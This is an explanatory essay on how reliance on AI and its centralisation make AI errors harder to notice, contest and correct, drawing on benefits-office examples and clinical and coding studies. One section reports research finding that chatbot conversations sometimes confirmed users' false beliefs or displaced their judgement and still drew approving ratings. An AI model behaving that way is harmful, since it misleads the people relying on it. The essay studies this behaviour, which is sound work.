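# How dependence on AI and its centralisation affect people's ability to challenge and correct it

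## How a deployed AI system gets corrected

Banks, schools, hospitals and government offices use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a school place, a treatment or a benefit. These systems make mistakes, and a system that did well in testing can make more of them once conditions change. Correcting them usually involves more than one organisation. The *provider* is the company that builds a model and supplies it to others. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system in its own work or decisions. Many deployers have no copy of the model and send each case to a *hosted model*, which runs on the provider's servers. The provider therefore controls which version they use and when it is available.

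Some people and organisations now rely on AI systems so heavily that they could hardly work without them, and many of these systems run on models and data centres that belong to a few firms. This dependence and centralisation often make errors harder to fix. But a single provider can also repair a fault for all its customers at once, and an office that relies on a tool every day has good reason to watch it for errors.

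### Contesting, recalibrating and correcting

To *contest* a decision or a system is to challenge it and demand a review. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, separate this from *recourse*. A rejected loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts the rejection as valid and asks what she should change to be approved, such as paying off a debt. An applicant who contests the rejection believes the bank misjudged her and looks for evidence to overturn it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes the two by time, with recourse aimed at a future decision and contestation at a past one. The difference matters greatly for correction because recourse leaves the system unchanged, and the applicant adapts to the model, including its faults.

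An explanation alone does not enable people to challenge a decision. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of an applicant who learns that a bank refused her because her credit history is too short and her debts are too high for her income. She still has no way to show that the refusal was wrong.

A loan decision can be wrong in two senses, which Freiesleben and colleagues define formally. Let *y* be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. The *normatively* correct decision equals *y*. The bank cannot see *y*, so it uses data *x* about her. The *epistemically* correct decision is to approve the loan if the probability of repayment given *x* exceeds a threshold that reflects how much risk the bank accepts. The bank's actual decision depends on a model's estimate of that probability and on its copy of *x*, and either can be inaccurate. An applicant may also suffer a normative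 error without an epistemic one, if her probability of repayment given *x* is below the threshold but she would have repaid. Someone has to look at her case to correct this error, because a more accurate estimate from the same data will not help her.

*Recalibrating* means adjusting a system, or people's trust in it, so that stated confidence matches actual accuracy again. If a model gives each of a hundred claims a 90 percent chance of being improper and only 60 turn out to be, the provider can rescale the scores, or the staff can learn to read them with more doubt. People can trust a system too much or too little. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes a traditional scheme in which people over-rely when they follow incorrect advice and under-rely when they fail to follow correct advice.

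Correcting an AI system includes reversing its decisions and changing, stopping or replacing the system itself. A tribunal can reverse one decision while the model behind it continues to make the same mistake in other cases. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), a study of public defenders in the United States, notes that people may contest a single output, a decision that someone based on it, or the system as a whole. Further procedures are needed to turn individual cases into changes to the system. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) suggests petitions for amendment, periodic reviews of recurring issues, and public statements on how appeals have refined policy.

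### Reliance and dependence

In ordinary reliance, people let a system do part of their work because it does that part well enough. They become *dependent* on it when working without it becomes difficult or impossible. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), which concerns software engineers, treats dependence as a functional adaptation that need not be a problem, and distinguishes it from *overreliance*, where users trust a system beyond its capability. Frequent use alone is weak evidence of dependence. The criteria in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with chatbots, do not count even very long and intensive use as "dependency" if the person still functions independently and has other resources to turn to.

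Dependence on an AI system and overreliance on it can each occur without the other. A programmer who accepts insecure code from an AI assistant, though she has the expertise to know better, over-relies on it in the sense of *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), but she may be able to stop using it tomorrow. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a financial firm that runs an accurate, fair and well-documented system on one external model, with no rehearsed way to carry on if the provider changes or withdraws the model. The firm would be stuck if something went wrong, even though nobody there trusts the system too much.

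### Where centralisation occurs

*Centralisation* means that many uses depend on a few models, providers, data centres or decision rules. The remedies differ, so it helps to know which of these someone means.

Infrastructure means the chips, data centres and cloud services that models run on. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures its concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000. Leading-edge lithography, the printing of circuits onto chips, also scores 10,000, and advanced chip packaging scores 8,100. Cloud services score 1,410, about the same as a market split equally among seven firms. That is below 1,800, the threshold United States agencies use for a highly concentrated market.

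Models are less concentrated on this measure than most public debate would suggest. Akimitsu puts concentration in the usage of leading models near 1,150, equivalent to roughly nine equal-sized firms. This is a single-author working paper, and a market-wide index cannot show whether all the benefits offices in a country use the same model. It also cannot show whether different firms' models fail differently. Even models from separate developers may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to chart the links between about 9,700 organisations. Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most links. Some of that prominence must come from the method, since the search started from 36 model providers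 that included those five or their AI divisions.

Decision rules can be centralised even when no large AI company is involved. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), describes how the British exams regulator Ofqual standardised grades in 2020 with an algorithm that used each school's past results. About 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The same rule applied to the whole cohort, and switching cloud suppliers would not have changed the grades.

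### The five steps

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981), a paper in the sociology of law, describes three early stages on the way from an injury to a remedy: a person perceives that something has harmed her (naming), holds someone responsible (blaming), and asks that party for a remedy (claiming). For example, shipyard workers took it for granted that they would be short of breath after ten years of installing insulation. Asbestosis became grounds for compensation only when they stopped taking this for granted. According to the paper, most injuries drop out at these stages, long before they could reach a court.

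Correction of an AI system runs through a similar chain:

1. An error leaves a trace, such as a log entry or a payment that does not add up.
2. Someone notices it.
3. Someone competent judges whether the system is at fault.
4. Someone with standing objects, meaning someone whose complaint the deployer or provider has to answer.
5. Someone with power changes, stops or replaces the system.

The order of these steps can vary, since a claimant may object before any expert has looked, and one person may take several steps. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a single overseer needs the power to make a difference, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. When several people share the work, a complaint can also get lost between them even if each does her part.

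Traces are a particular weak point of AI systems. Shelby describes "silent degradation", in which a model keeps returning answers on time and in the right format while the answers get worse. Monitoring that only checks whether the service is running will miss this. Centralisation could make the degradation easier to detect, because a provider with many customers may be able to see a pattern that no single customer can. But it could also make detection harder for the deployer, if the records that would reveal the fault are on the provider's servers and the deployer has no access to them.

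Noticing an error requires attention and knowing where to look. The EDPS points out that people may not even know that an automated system contributed to a decision about them. Dependence also makes noticing harder for staff, because those who have long found a system right have little reason to keep checking it. But staff who use it daily may spot an odd result that an occasional user would miss.

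People may lose the skill needed for competent judgement once a machine does the task for them. A large provider can afford specialists that a county office cannot. Those specialists will know the model well, but perhaps not the local rules or the claimant's circumstances.

*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) lists what someone must settle before people can object to a decision: what they can contest, who may contest it, who is accountable for it, and what kind of review follows. Cen and colleagues note that long supply chains make it harder to tell who is accountable, because responsibility is split among many organisations. A central complaints body could simplify this and collect similar complaints in one place.

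People often have less power to correct an AI system in practice than they do on paper. In Poland, between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories of support, and client advisers had formal authority to override it. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), heavy workloads and poor training made this difficult, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Dependence can similarly limit a whole organisation, which may keep a faulty system running because abandoning it would cost too much. With centralisation, both a fault in a widely used model and its repair can spread to every application built on it.

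### A benefits office in numbers

An invented example shows what delay costs. A benefits office sends 10,000 claims a month through a hosted model. Of these, 1,000 are improper and 9,000 honest. The model flags 80 percent of the improper claims and 5 percent of the honest ones. Then the government changes the filing rules, honest claimants' forms begin to look unusual to the model, and it flags 8 percent of them. (Researchers call such a change a *distribution shift*: the cases a system meets now differ from those in its building and testing.)

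| Claims per month | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Improper claims flagged | 800 | 800 |
| Honest claims flagged | 450 | 720 |
| All flags | 1,250 | 1,520 |
| Honest claims as a share of all flags | 36% | 47% |

The model now flags 270 more honest people every month. A manager who tracks only the number of improper claims caught sees no change, because that number is still 800. Overall accuracy falls only from 93.5 to 90.8 percent.

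The extra harm depends on how long this goes on:

*extra harm = extra errors per month × (months to notice + months to decide + months to repair)*

Suppose the office takes six months to notice the problem, two to decide that the model is at fault and must change, and one to get it repaired. Over those nine months, the model flags 270 × 9 = 2,430 more honest people than it would have at the old rate. Repairing it instantly would spare only 270 of them, while noticing after two months instead of six would spare 1,080.

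The formula is crude. It counts the people flagged but not the harm to each, which might be a phone call or three months without money. It also leaves out the 450 honest people a month whom the model flagged even when it worked as intended. And repair prevents new errors but does nothing for the 2,430 people already affected, who still need someone to reopen their cases.

If ten offices of this size used the same model under the same new rules, it would flag 2,700 more honest people a month, but one repair would end the problem in all ten. Whether ten separate models would do better than this centralised one depends on how many of them would also fail under the new rules and how long each office would take to notice.

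### The two sides of friction

*Friction* is the time, effort or delay that a step in a process requires of the people in it. The benefits office bought its model to remove some of it. If caseworkers spend ten minutes on each claim they review, the 1,520 flagged claims take about 253 hours a month, while reviewing every claim would take nearly 1,700 hours and keep honest claimants waiting for their money.

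But somebody also reads the file in those ten minutes. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that designers should deliberately restore some friction. A caseworker might have to record her own view before she sees the model's output, or verify a consequential action before the system proceeds. Their position paper collects proposals without testing them as a package, and they concede that users may dislike systems that curb overreliance. More friction also does not always lead to more checking. People who must approve one prompt after another develop what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely at what they approve.

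The effect of friction also depends on who bears it. An extra ten minutes of a caseworker's time may expose an error, but an extra two hours of forms for the claimant will more likely keep it hidden, because she gives up and the office never hears from her. This is one reason *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* asks for low-friction filing of appeals. In the invented office, the first person able to connect the rise in flags with the new filing rules might well be a caseworker reading a form, or a claimant who phones to ask what was wrong with hers.

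## Why errors can go unseen after conditions change

The invented benefits office had one clue that something was wrong: its monthly flags rose from 1,250 to 1,520. More improper claims could have caused the same rise. Suppose the filing rules had stayed the same and improper claims had increased from 1,000 to 1,360 a month. The model would flag 80 percent of them and 5 percent of the 8,640 honest claims, for a total of 1,520. About 72 percent of those flags would be correct, up from 64 percent, and the office would have good reason to hire more investigators. After the actual change in filing rules, only 53 percent of the flags are correct. The manager cannot tell which situation she is in until someone investigates the claims.

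### Types of distribution shift

Let *x* be the contents of a claim form, and let *y* be 1 if the claim is improper and 0 if it is honest. Statisticians classify distribution shifts by which part of the relationship between *x* and *y* changes.

In *covariate shift*, the mix of forms P(*x*) changes, but the probability that a given form is improper, P(*y*|*x*), stays the same. If a large employer closes, the office may suddenly receive many claims from people with irregular freelance income. These claims are no more likely to be improper than they were last year, but the model's scores for them may be inaccurate because its training data included few of them.

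*Label shift* means that the share of improper claims, P(*y*), changes while improper and honest claims each look the same as before. Suppose a publicity campaign halves improper claims to 500 a month. The model still flags 80 percent of those and 5 percent of the 9,500 honest claims, giving 400 correct flags and 475 wrong ones. Only 46 percent of flags are now correct, although the model distinguishes the two kinds of claim as well as before.

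In *concept drift*, P(*y*|*x*) changes. For example, if the government lowers the limit on a claimant's savings, a form that was proper in March may be improper in April. Real changes often mix these types. The new filing rules altered the forms that honest people send in, which changed P(*x*), and made an unusual form weaker evidence of an improper claim, which changed P(*y*|*x*).

Concept drift can be the hardest shift to detect because the model's output depends only on its input, *x*. If the same mix of forms keeps arriving, the model produces the same scores in the same proportions, however many of those scores are now wrong. Other shifts are easy to notice. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that hospitals' alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, changed so much in the first wave of COVID-19 that one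 hospital temporarily turned them off.

### Calibration under shift

An organisation that learns the true outcomes can still miss a problem if it uses the wrong measure. One common measure is the AUROC (or AUC), the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it would be the same if every score were twice as high as it should be.

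*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* shows that a model's forecasts can get much worse while it still ranks patients accurately. The model estimated which emergency patients a hospital would admit. Its AUROC, which measures ranking, was 0.860 on its training data from 2016 and 2017 and averaged 0.875 over simulated use from 2018 to 2023. Meanwhile, the average daily error in the predicted number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Someone tracking only the AUROC would have seen a slight improvement and missed the growing error. A bed forecast adds up many patients' probabilities, so small errors in the same direction accumulate even when the ranking stays accurate.

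Caseworkers in the benefits office learned over the years that about two in three of the model's flags are right. After the rules change, the model puts the same label on flagged claims, so the caseworkers have no reason to doubt it more than before.

### Selective labels

The errors described so far could be discovered because the office investigates every flagged claim and finds out which ones were honest. It does not investigate unflagged claims. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because the system's own decisions determine which cases ever get a true answer. A bank has the same problem with rejected applicants, since it never learns whether they would have repaid.

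Suppose that people who file improper claims find a new way to do it, and the share the model detects falls from 80 to 60 percent. The model now misses 400 improper claims a month instead of 200. The office pays all of them, and the 200 extra misses appear in no record. The manager does see that confirmed improper claims have fallen from 800 to 600. But she would see almost the same figures if the model were working as well as ever and people were simply cheating less:

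| Claims per month | Detection falls to 60% | Improper claims fall to 750 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the office investigates | 1,050 | about 1,060 |
| Improper claims it confirms | 600 | 600 |
| Improper claims it pays without knowing | 400 | 150 |

She may well congratulate her staff on deterring fraud. If the office counts every uninvestigated claim as honest, its records will show a perfect detection rate for the model, with all 600 known improper claims caught. Retraining the model on those records would make things worse, because they label the 400 missed claims as honest.

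Hospitals are in a better position to notice a model's errors, because a patient with sepsis usually becomes visibly ill whether or not the model raised an alert, but someone still has to count the patients it missed. Epic Systems, whose electronic health records many US hospitals use, supplies a sepsis model with them. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study in two county emergency departments, cites earlier research on admitted patients in which version 1 of the model detected 33 percent of sepsis cases and 12 percent of its alerts were correct. At those rates, a hospital with 100 septic patients would get about 275 alerts, 33 of them correct, and no alert for the other 67 patients. Doctors would recognise many of those 67 on their own, and nobody would have much reason to record them as failures of the model.

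Results also varied greatly between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across external validations. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, version 1 had fixed coefficients, so it could not adapt to a hospital's own patients and record-keeping. Epic released version 2 in November 2022 and trains it on each hospital's data.

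The new version ranks patients much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluated it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The model still produced a great many alerts, most of them false, and its performance varied considerably between institutions. The study therefore recommends that every hospital validate the model on its own patients. Local training makes this more important, because a good result at one hospital no longer comes from quite the same model that another hospital uses.

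### Performative prediction

A model in use can also change the outcomes that people later use to judge it, which researchers call *performative prediction*. For example, the SPARRA score predicts emergency hospital admissions in Scotland, and *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that general practitioners already see version 3 scores and may act on them. If a doctor prevents an admission, the data for version 4 will contain a patient who looked high-risk but stayed out of hospital.

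In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated what happens when hospitals retrain a model on such data. They divided records of about 130,000 intensive-care admissions from Boston and New York into ten periods and trained a model to predict death. For each following period, they assumed that doctors acted on some of the correct warnings and saved those patients, so they changed the patients' records from "died" to "survived" and retrained the model on the altered data. In each round, they set the alarm threshold to catch 90 percent of deaths.

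Even when only 5 percent of correct warnings saved a patient, a single retraining cut the model's specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. Specificity is the share of survivors for whom the model raises no alarm, so false alarms rose from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023, and ACP Internist reports that it gives a range of 9 to 39 percent for this loss of specificity.

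Specificity fluctuated a lot between periods, so the drop to 0.27 is probably not the most representative figure. Averaged over all rounds of retraining, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when one in twenty correct warnings saved a patient, and to 0.41 when half did. Most of the decline therefore occurred even when few warnings saved a patient.

In a simulation with assumed rates of success, Vaid and colleagues also found that acting on one model's predictions can distort the data used to train another. Preventing acute kidney injury prevents some of the deaths that would have followed, and a mortality model trained on the resulting records lost 8 to 15 percent of its specificity. Excluding patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction, or marking them in the data, helped only partly. Nobody has yet shown losses of this size in a working hospital.

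In other simulations, retraining improved performance. In the study of hospital beds, retraining every six months raised the average AUROC from 0.875 to 0.893. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports a calibration error of 0.031 with weekly retraining and 0.052 with none. These findings are compatible with the results on intensive care because both studies replayed past records, so presumably no doctor had acted on the predictions and they had not affected the outcomes. Retraining works well when conditions change, as long as the model has not itself been changing the outcomes. A hospital cannot tell whether it has unless it records which predictions its doctors acted on.

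### Version changes and narrow tasks

A hosted model can change even when the conditions it is used in have not. Shelby lists a provider's change to the underlying model, along with shifts in the data, as a cause of silent degradation. He bases this on how such services work and does not measure how often it happens.

In the benefits office, a new version of the model might still flag 1,250 claims a month but catch 700 improper ones instead of 800, and flag 550 honest ones instead of 450. The monthly total would not reveal the change. One way to detect it is to keep a few hundred old claims with known answers and run them through the model every week. New rules or new kinds of claimant cannot affect the model's answers to these old claims, so a marked change in the answers points to a change in the model. The test must allow for some variation because, as Shelby notes, an AI system may not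 produce identical outputs from identical inputs. The test also cannot detect changes in the claims people submit, so the office needs fresh cases to check for those.

General-purpose models may also leave out a serious problem because nobody asked about it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested four models on 64 short radiology scenarios, each with a nodule in the lung and an unrelated emergency, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked for all significant findings, the models reported the emergency almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the emergency in 8 percent of scenarios, GPT-4o mini in 9 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 percent. The two GPT models completed the requested work-up about nine times in ten, so they would have scored well on a test of that task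 alone.

A fair objection is that these models were following instructions. Shin replies that people miss things for the same reason, as in the experiment where viewers counting basketball passes overlook a person in a gorilla suit. Whether the model was following instructions makes little difference to a patient whose collapsed lung goes unreported. The omission is also avoidable. In a smaller test on 24 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.8 reported the emergency 96 percent of the time even when instructed not to, while GPT-5 left it out of every usable answer. The evidence is limited because it comes from a single author's constructed scenarios, with language models as judges, and several of the models are already old.

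After deployment, a model follows instructions written before conditions changed. For example, a model that the benefits office asked to check stated income against tax records may never mention a new kind of forged document on the same form. Shin found that a second model, asked to look for anything the first had left out, caught all 24 omissions but also raised false alerts in 3 of 24 cases without an emergency. At that rate, checking 10,000 claims a month would produce about 1,250 false alerts, as many as the office's original total of flags.

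### Favourable ratings

Providers and deployers often ask users whether they were satisfied, which is easy and produces a lot of data but works poorly when the harm is a user's mistaken belief. *Who's in Charge?*, a paper whose researchers include several employees of the AI company Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.ai. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her moral judgement, or lead her to hand over decisions that depend on her values. At the severe level, the potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the three, found in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

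To see how potential harm related to user satisfaction, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were more mixed when the transcript contained signs of actual harm. They were above average when users had adopted a false belief, but well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words or adopted its judgements against their own values. Many of these users voiced regret, for example over sending a partner a message the chatbot had drafted. Some users with false beliefs had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most of them still believed what the chatbot had confirmed.

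Ratings therefore picked up harm only when people recognised it. The share of potentially harmful conversations in the rated data also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers could not establish, and a provider could not have detected the rise from approval rates. These findings are limited because people who click a rating are not typical users, they rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better answer. Another Claude model classified the conversations, although its labels were usually close to human ones. In a separate test with artificial prompts, a model that Anthropic had trained to predict human preferences neither favoured nor discouraged potentially harmful answers overall, so it is uncertain how far training on approval makes the problem worse.

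### Random audits, outcome tracking and held-out groups

The most direct way to find missed cases is to investigate a random sample of those the system did not flag. In the benefits office, 200 of the 8,750 unflagged claims are improper while the model works normally. When detection falls to 60 percent, 400 of 8,950 are improper. A monthly audit of 300 unflagged claims would find about seven improper ones in the first case and thirteen in the second. Thirteen in 300 corresponds to roughly 390 misses among all unflagged claims. One month's sample gives a wide range, about 200 to 650, but over three months the office would expect to find around 40 improper claims instead of 21, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance.

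Auditing 300 claims a month takes 50 hours at ten minutes each, and a check thorough enough to find what the model missed will probably take longer. It also burdens claimants, since about 287 of the 300 are honest people who may have to send in documents. Auditing only suspicious-looking claims would find more improper ones per hour, but the office could no longer estimate how many it misses overall unless it knew each claim's chance of selection and corrected for it. *Who's in Charge?* could estimate the frequency of harmful conversations because it sampled Claude.ai conversations at random, regardless of what users thought of them.

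*Outcome tracking* means recording what eventually happened and comparing it with the prediction. *Surfacing best practices for AI software development and integration in healthcare* describes how Vanderbilt University Medical Center did this for two models in daily use, one predicting hospital readmissions and the other suicidal behaviour. The centre divided the observed number of outcomes by the expected number. The two models drifted in different ways, so the same review schedule may not suit both.

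Outcomes can take a long time to become known. US regulators first approved a computer aid for reading mammograms in 1998, and early studies found that it modestly increased cancer detection. *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit* recounts that almost 20 years passed before studies of national registries found no significant improvement in diagnostic accuracy.

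Neither method fully solves the problem of performative prediction. If a patient survives after an alert, the hospital cannot tell from the outcome alone whether the alert was wrong or the treatment worked. Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals record which predictions doctors acted on, and admit that hospitals may have to suspend a model until they have a system for recording this.

A *held-out group* gives cleaner evidence. The model scores every patient, but staff do not see the scores for a small random share of them, and the hospital compares those scores with what happens under ordinary care. Excluding treated patients afterwards, by contrast, removes many of the sickest from the data. The drawback of a held-out group is that its patients go without the warnings. That is easy to defend while nobody knows whether the model helps. If it does help, some of these patients will come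 to harm that an alert would have prevented, and the better the model is, the more of this harm the hospital must accept to keep checking that it still works.

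## Why people stop checking a system that usually works

Random audits and outcome tracking only help if reviewers examine each case carefully. A caseworker who audits 300 unflagged claims a month will find about 293 in order. After a year she will probably read faster, and if the model then starts to miss twice as many improper claims, she may skim the files that would reveal the change. People whose job is to approve an AI system's output have the same problem.

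### Complacency and bias

*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less because it usually works. *Automation bias* means following a system's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose the benefits office has its model draft a decision on each flagged claim. A caseworker who approves a draft without opening the file is complacent, even if the draft is right. If she opens the file, sees a payslip that contradicts the draft and still approves the draft, she shows automation bias.

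In *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) note that people who see the problem as automation bias tend to respond with warnings and training in scepticism, while those who see it as complacency add monitoring and alerts. Lin and colleagues consider both responses incomplete, because someone who notices that something is wrong may still not understand the task well enough to work out what.

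Automation bias is also easy to overestimate, since people make mistakes without machines too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a 2012 review in which Goddard and colleagues proposed counting only cases where someone first judges correctly and then changes their answer after wrong advice. Many studies can't identify these cases because they don't collect people's answers before showing them the advice.

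### The flight simulator experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people operated a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

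In one experiment, people had to steer and manage fuel while monitoring an automated system. After about 20 minutes, those whose automation had constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. In a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, participants caught failures very efficiently however reliable the automation was. So people could see the failures, but they stopped looking for them when they also had other tasks.

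Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the later research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, arises when several tasks compete for attention, and does not go away with simple practice. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias either. This may be because telling a busy person to watch more carefully does not reduce the other demands on her attention, and practice with a reliable system mostly teaches her that it is reliable.

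Research cited in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) found that people also show automation bias when they have only one task, so divided attention cannot be the whole explanation. They show more of it when the advice is harder to verify. Evidence on time pressure is mixed. It is also unclear how well findings from cockpits apply to offices. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 papers on how people work with automation and point out that most of this research concerns physical control tasks, often in emergencies.

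### Experienced radiologists

A radiologist reading a mammogram is closer to a caseworker with a file. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results:

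| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the best group still lost 37 percentage points. The review warns against applying these figures directly to hospitals, because the AI product was fictitious and was wrong far more often than a hospital would accept.

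The effect may not depend on the advice coming from a machine. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, doctors received advice written entirely by people, some of it labelled as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice made the doctors less accurate under either label. A hospital that replaces its AI tool with a confident senior colleague may therefore still have some of the same trouble.

### When skipping a check is rational

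Suppose two in a hundred of the benefits office's drafts are wrong. Reading the file takes a caseworker ten minutes, which costs the office $4 in wages, and we assume for simplicity that it always reveals any error in the draft. A wrong decision costs the office and the claimant $600 on average. If a caseworker approves a wrong draft, there is a one in twenty chance that someone traces the error back to them.

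| Over 1,000 drafts | She checks all of them | She checks none |
|---|---|---|
| Time she spends checking | 167 hours | 0 hours |
| Cost of that time | $4,000 | $0 |
| Wrong decisions | 0 | 20 |
| Cost of wrong decisions | $0 | $12,000 |
| Errors someone traces to her | 0 | 1 |

She saves about a month of work by checking nothing, and risks roughly one reprimand. Her colleague who reads every file will miss the monthly target. Meanwhile, the office and its claimants are $8,000 worse off. This can happen without anyone being lazy or misjudging the model's accuracy.

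With these numbers, checking a draft is worthwhile for the office as long as more than one draft in 150 is wrong. But this calculation counts only the errors that checks prevent, and checks also reveal when the error rate rises. An office that stopped checking because the error rate had fallen to one in 200 would not find out that new filing rules had pushed it to one in 20. The caseworker also has little encouragement to keep checking, because at one error in 200, someone who checks ten drafts a day finds a mistake about once a month.

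Users of AI describe much the same trade-off. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users, who checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, and when the system had done well so far. Some did this deliberately, while others realised only later that they had not been paying attention, for example when an article the AI had cited turned out not to exist.

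### Doctors and wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to critically evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of the doctors consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

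Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 28 points.

However, the trial had no group that worked without the model. The doctors with flawed recommendations did not get correct advice in three cases, and that may explain some of the gap. So the result shows that the quality of the advice affected doctors despite their training, but not that wrong advice left them worse off than no advice.

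Other trials found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a test of a model with pathologists, run by its developers. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 readings, or 0.6 percent, and 12 of those met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Those 12 were a tenth of the model's wrong predictions, so the harm was rare mainly because the model was rarely wrong. If a change in the data made errors more common, the harm would presumably become more common too.

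*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs of copying in real consultations. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, and the two groups did not differ significantly in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence about individual errors, because a few doctors could follow bad advice without making the notes look different on average.

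### Programmers and silent defects

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps with little human involvement, so the person in charge has to judge work she did not do and may not have followed. Dissanayake and colleagues studied this by having 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an error that made automated checks fail. In the remaining two, it had a *silent defect*, an error that the checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

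Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In most of these failures, participants did check the work but didn't check for the right thing. They did some checking beyond what the researchers required in 65 of the 71 tasks. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this. A participant had to think of testing a charge together with an equal refund, which should give zero. Across all the silent-defect tasks, participants obtained evidence that could expose the defect in 35, recognised the defect in 30 of those and fixed it in 26. They fixed the defect in two other tasks by other means.

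Beginner programmers fixed 17 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect on the share fixed. If oversight depends on being able to do the task, a long-term loss of that ability would weaken oversight.

A visible failure seems to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The drop fits the flight simulator results, where people became complacent about automation that behaved consistently.

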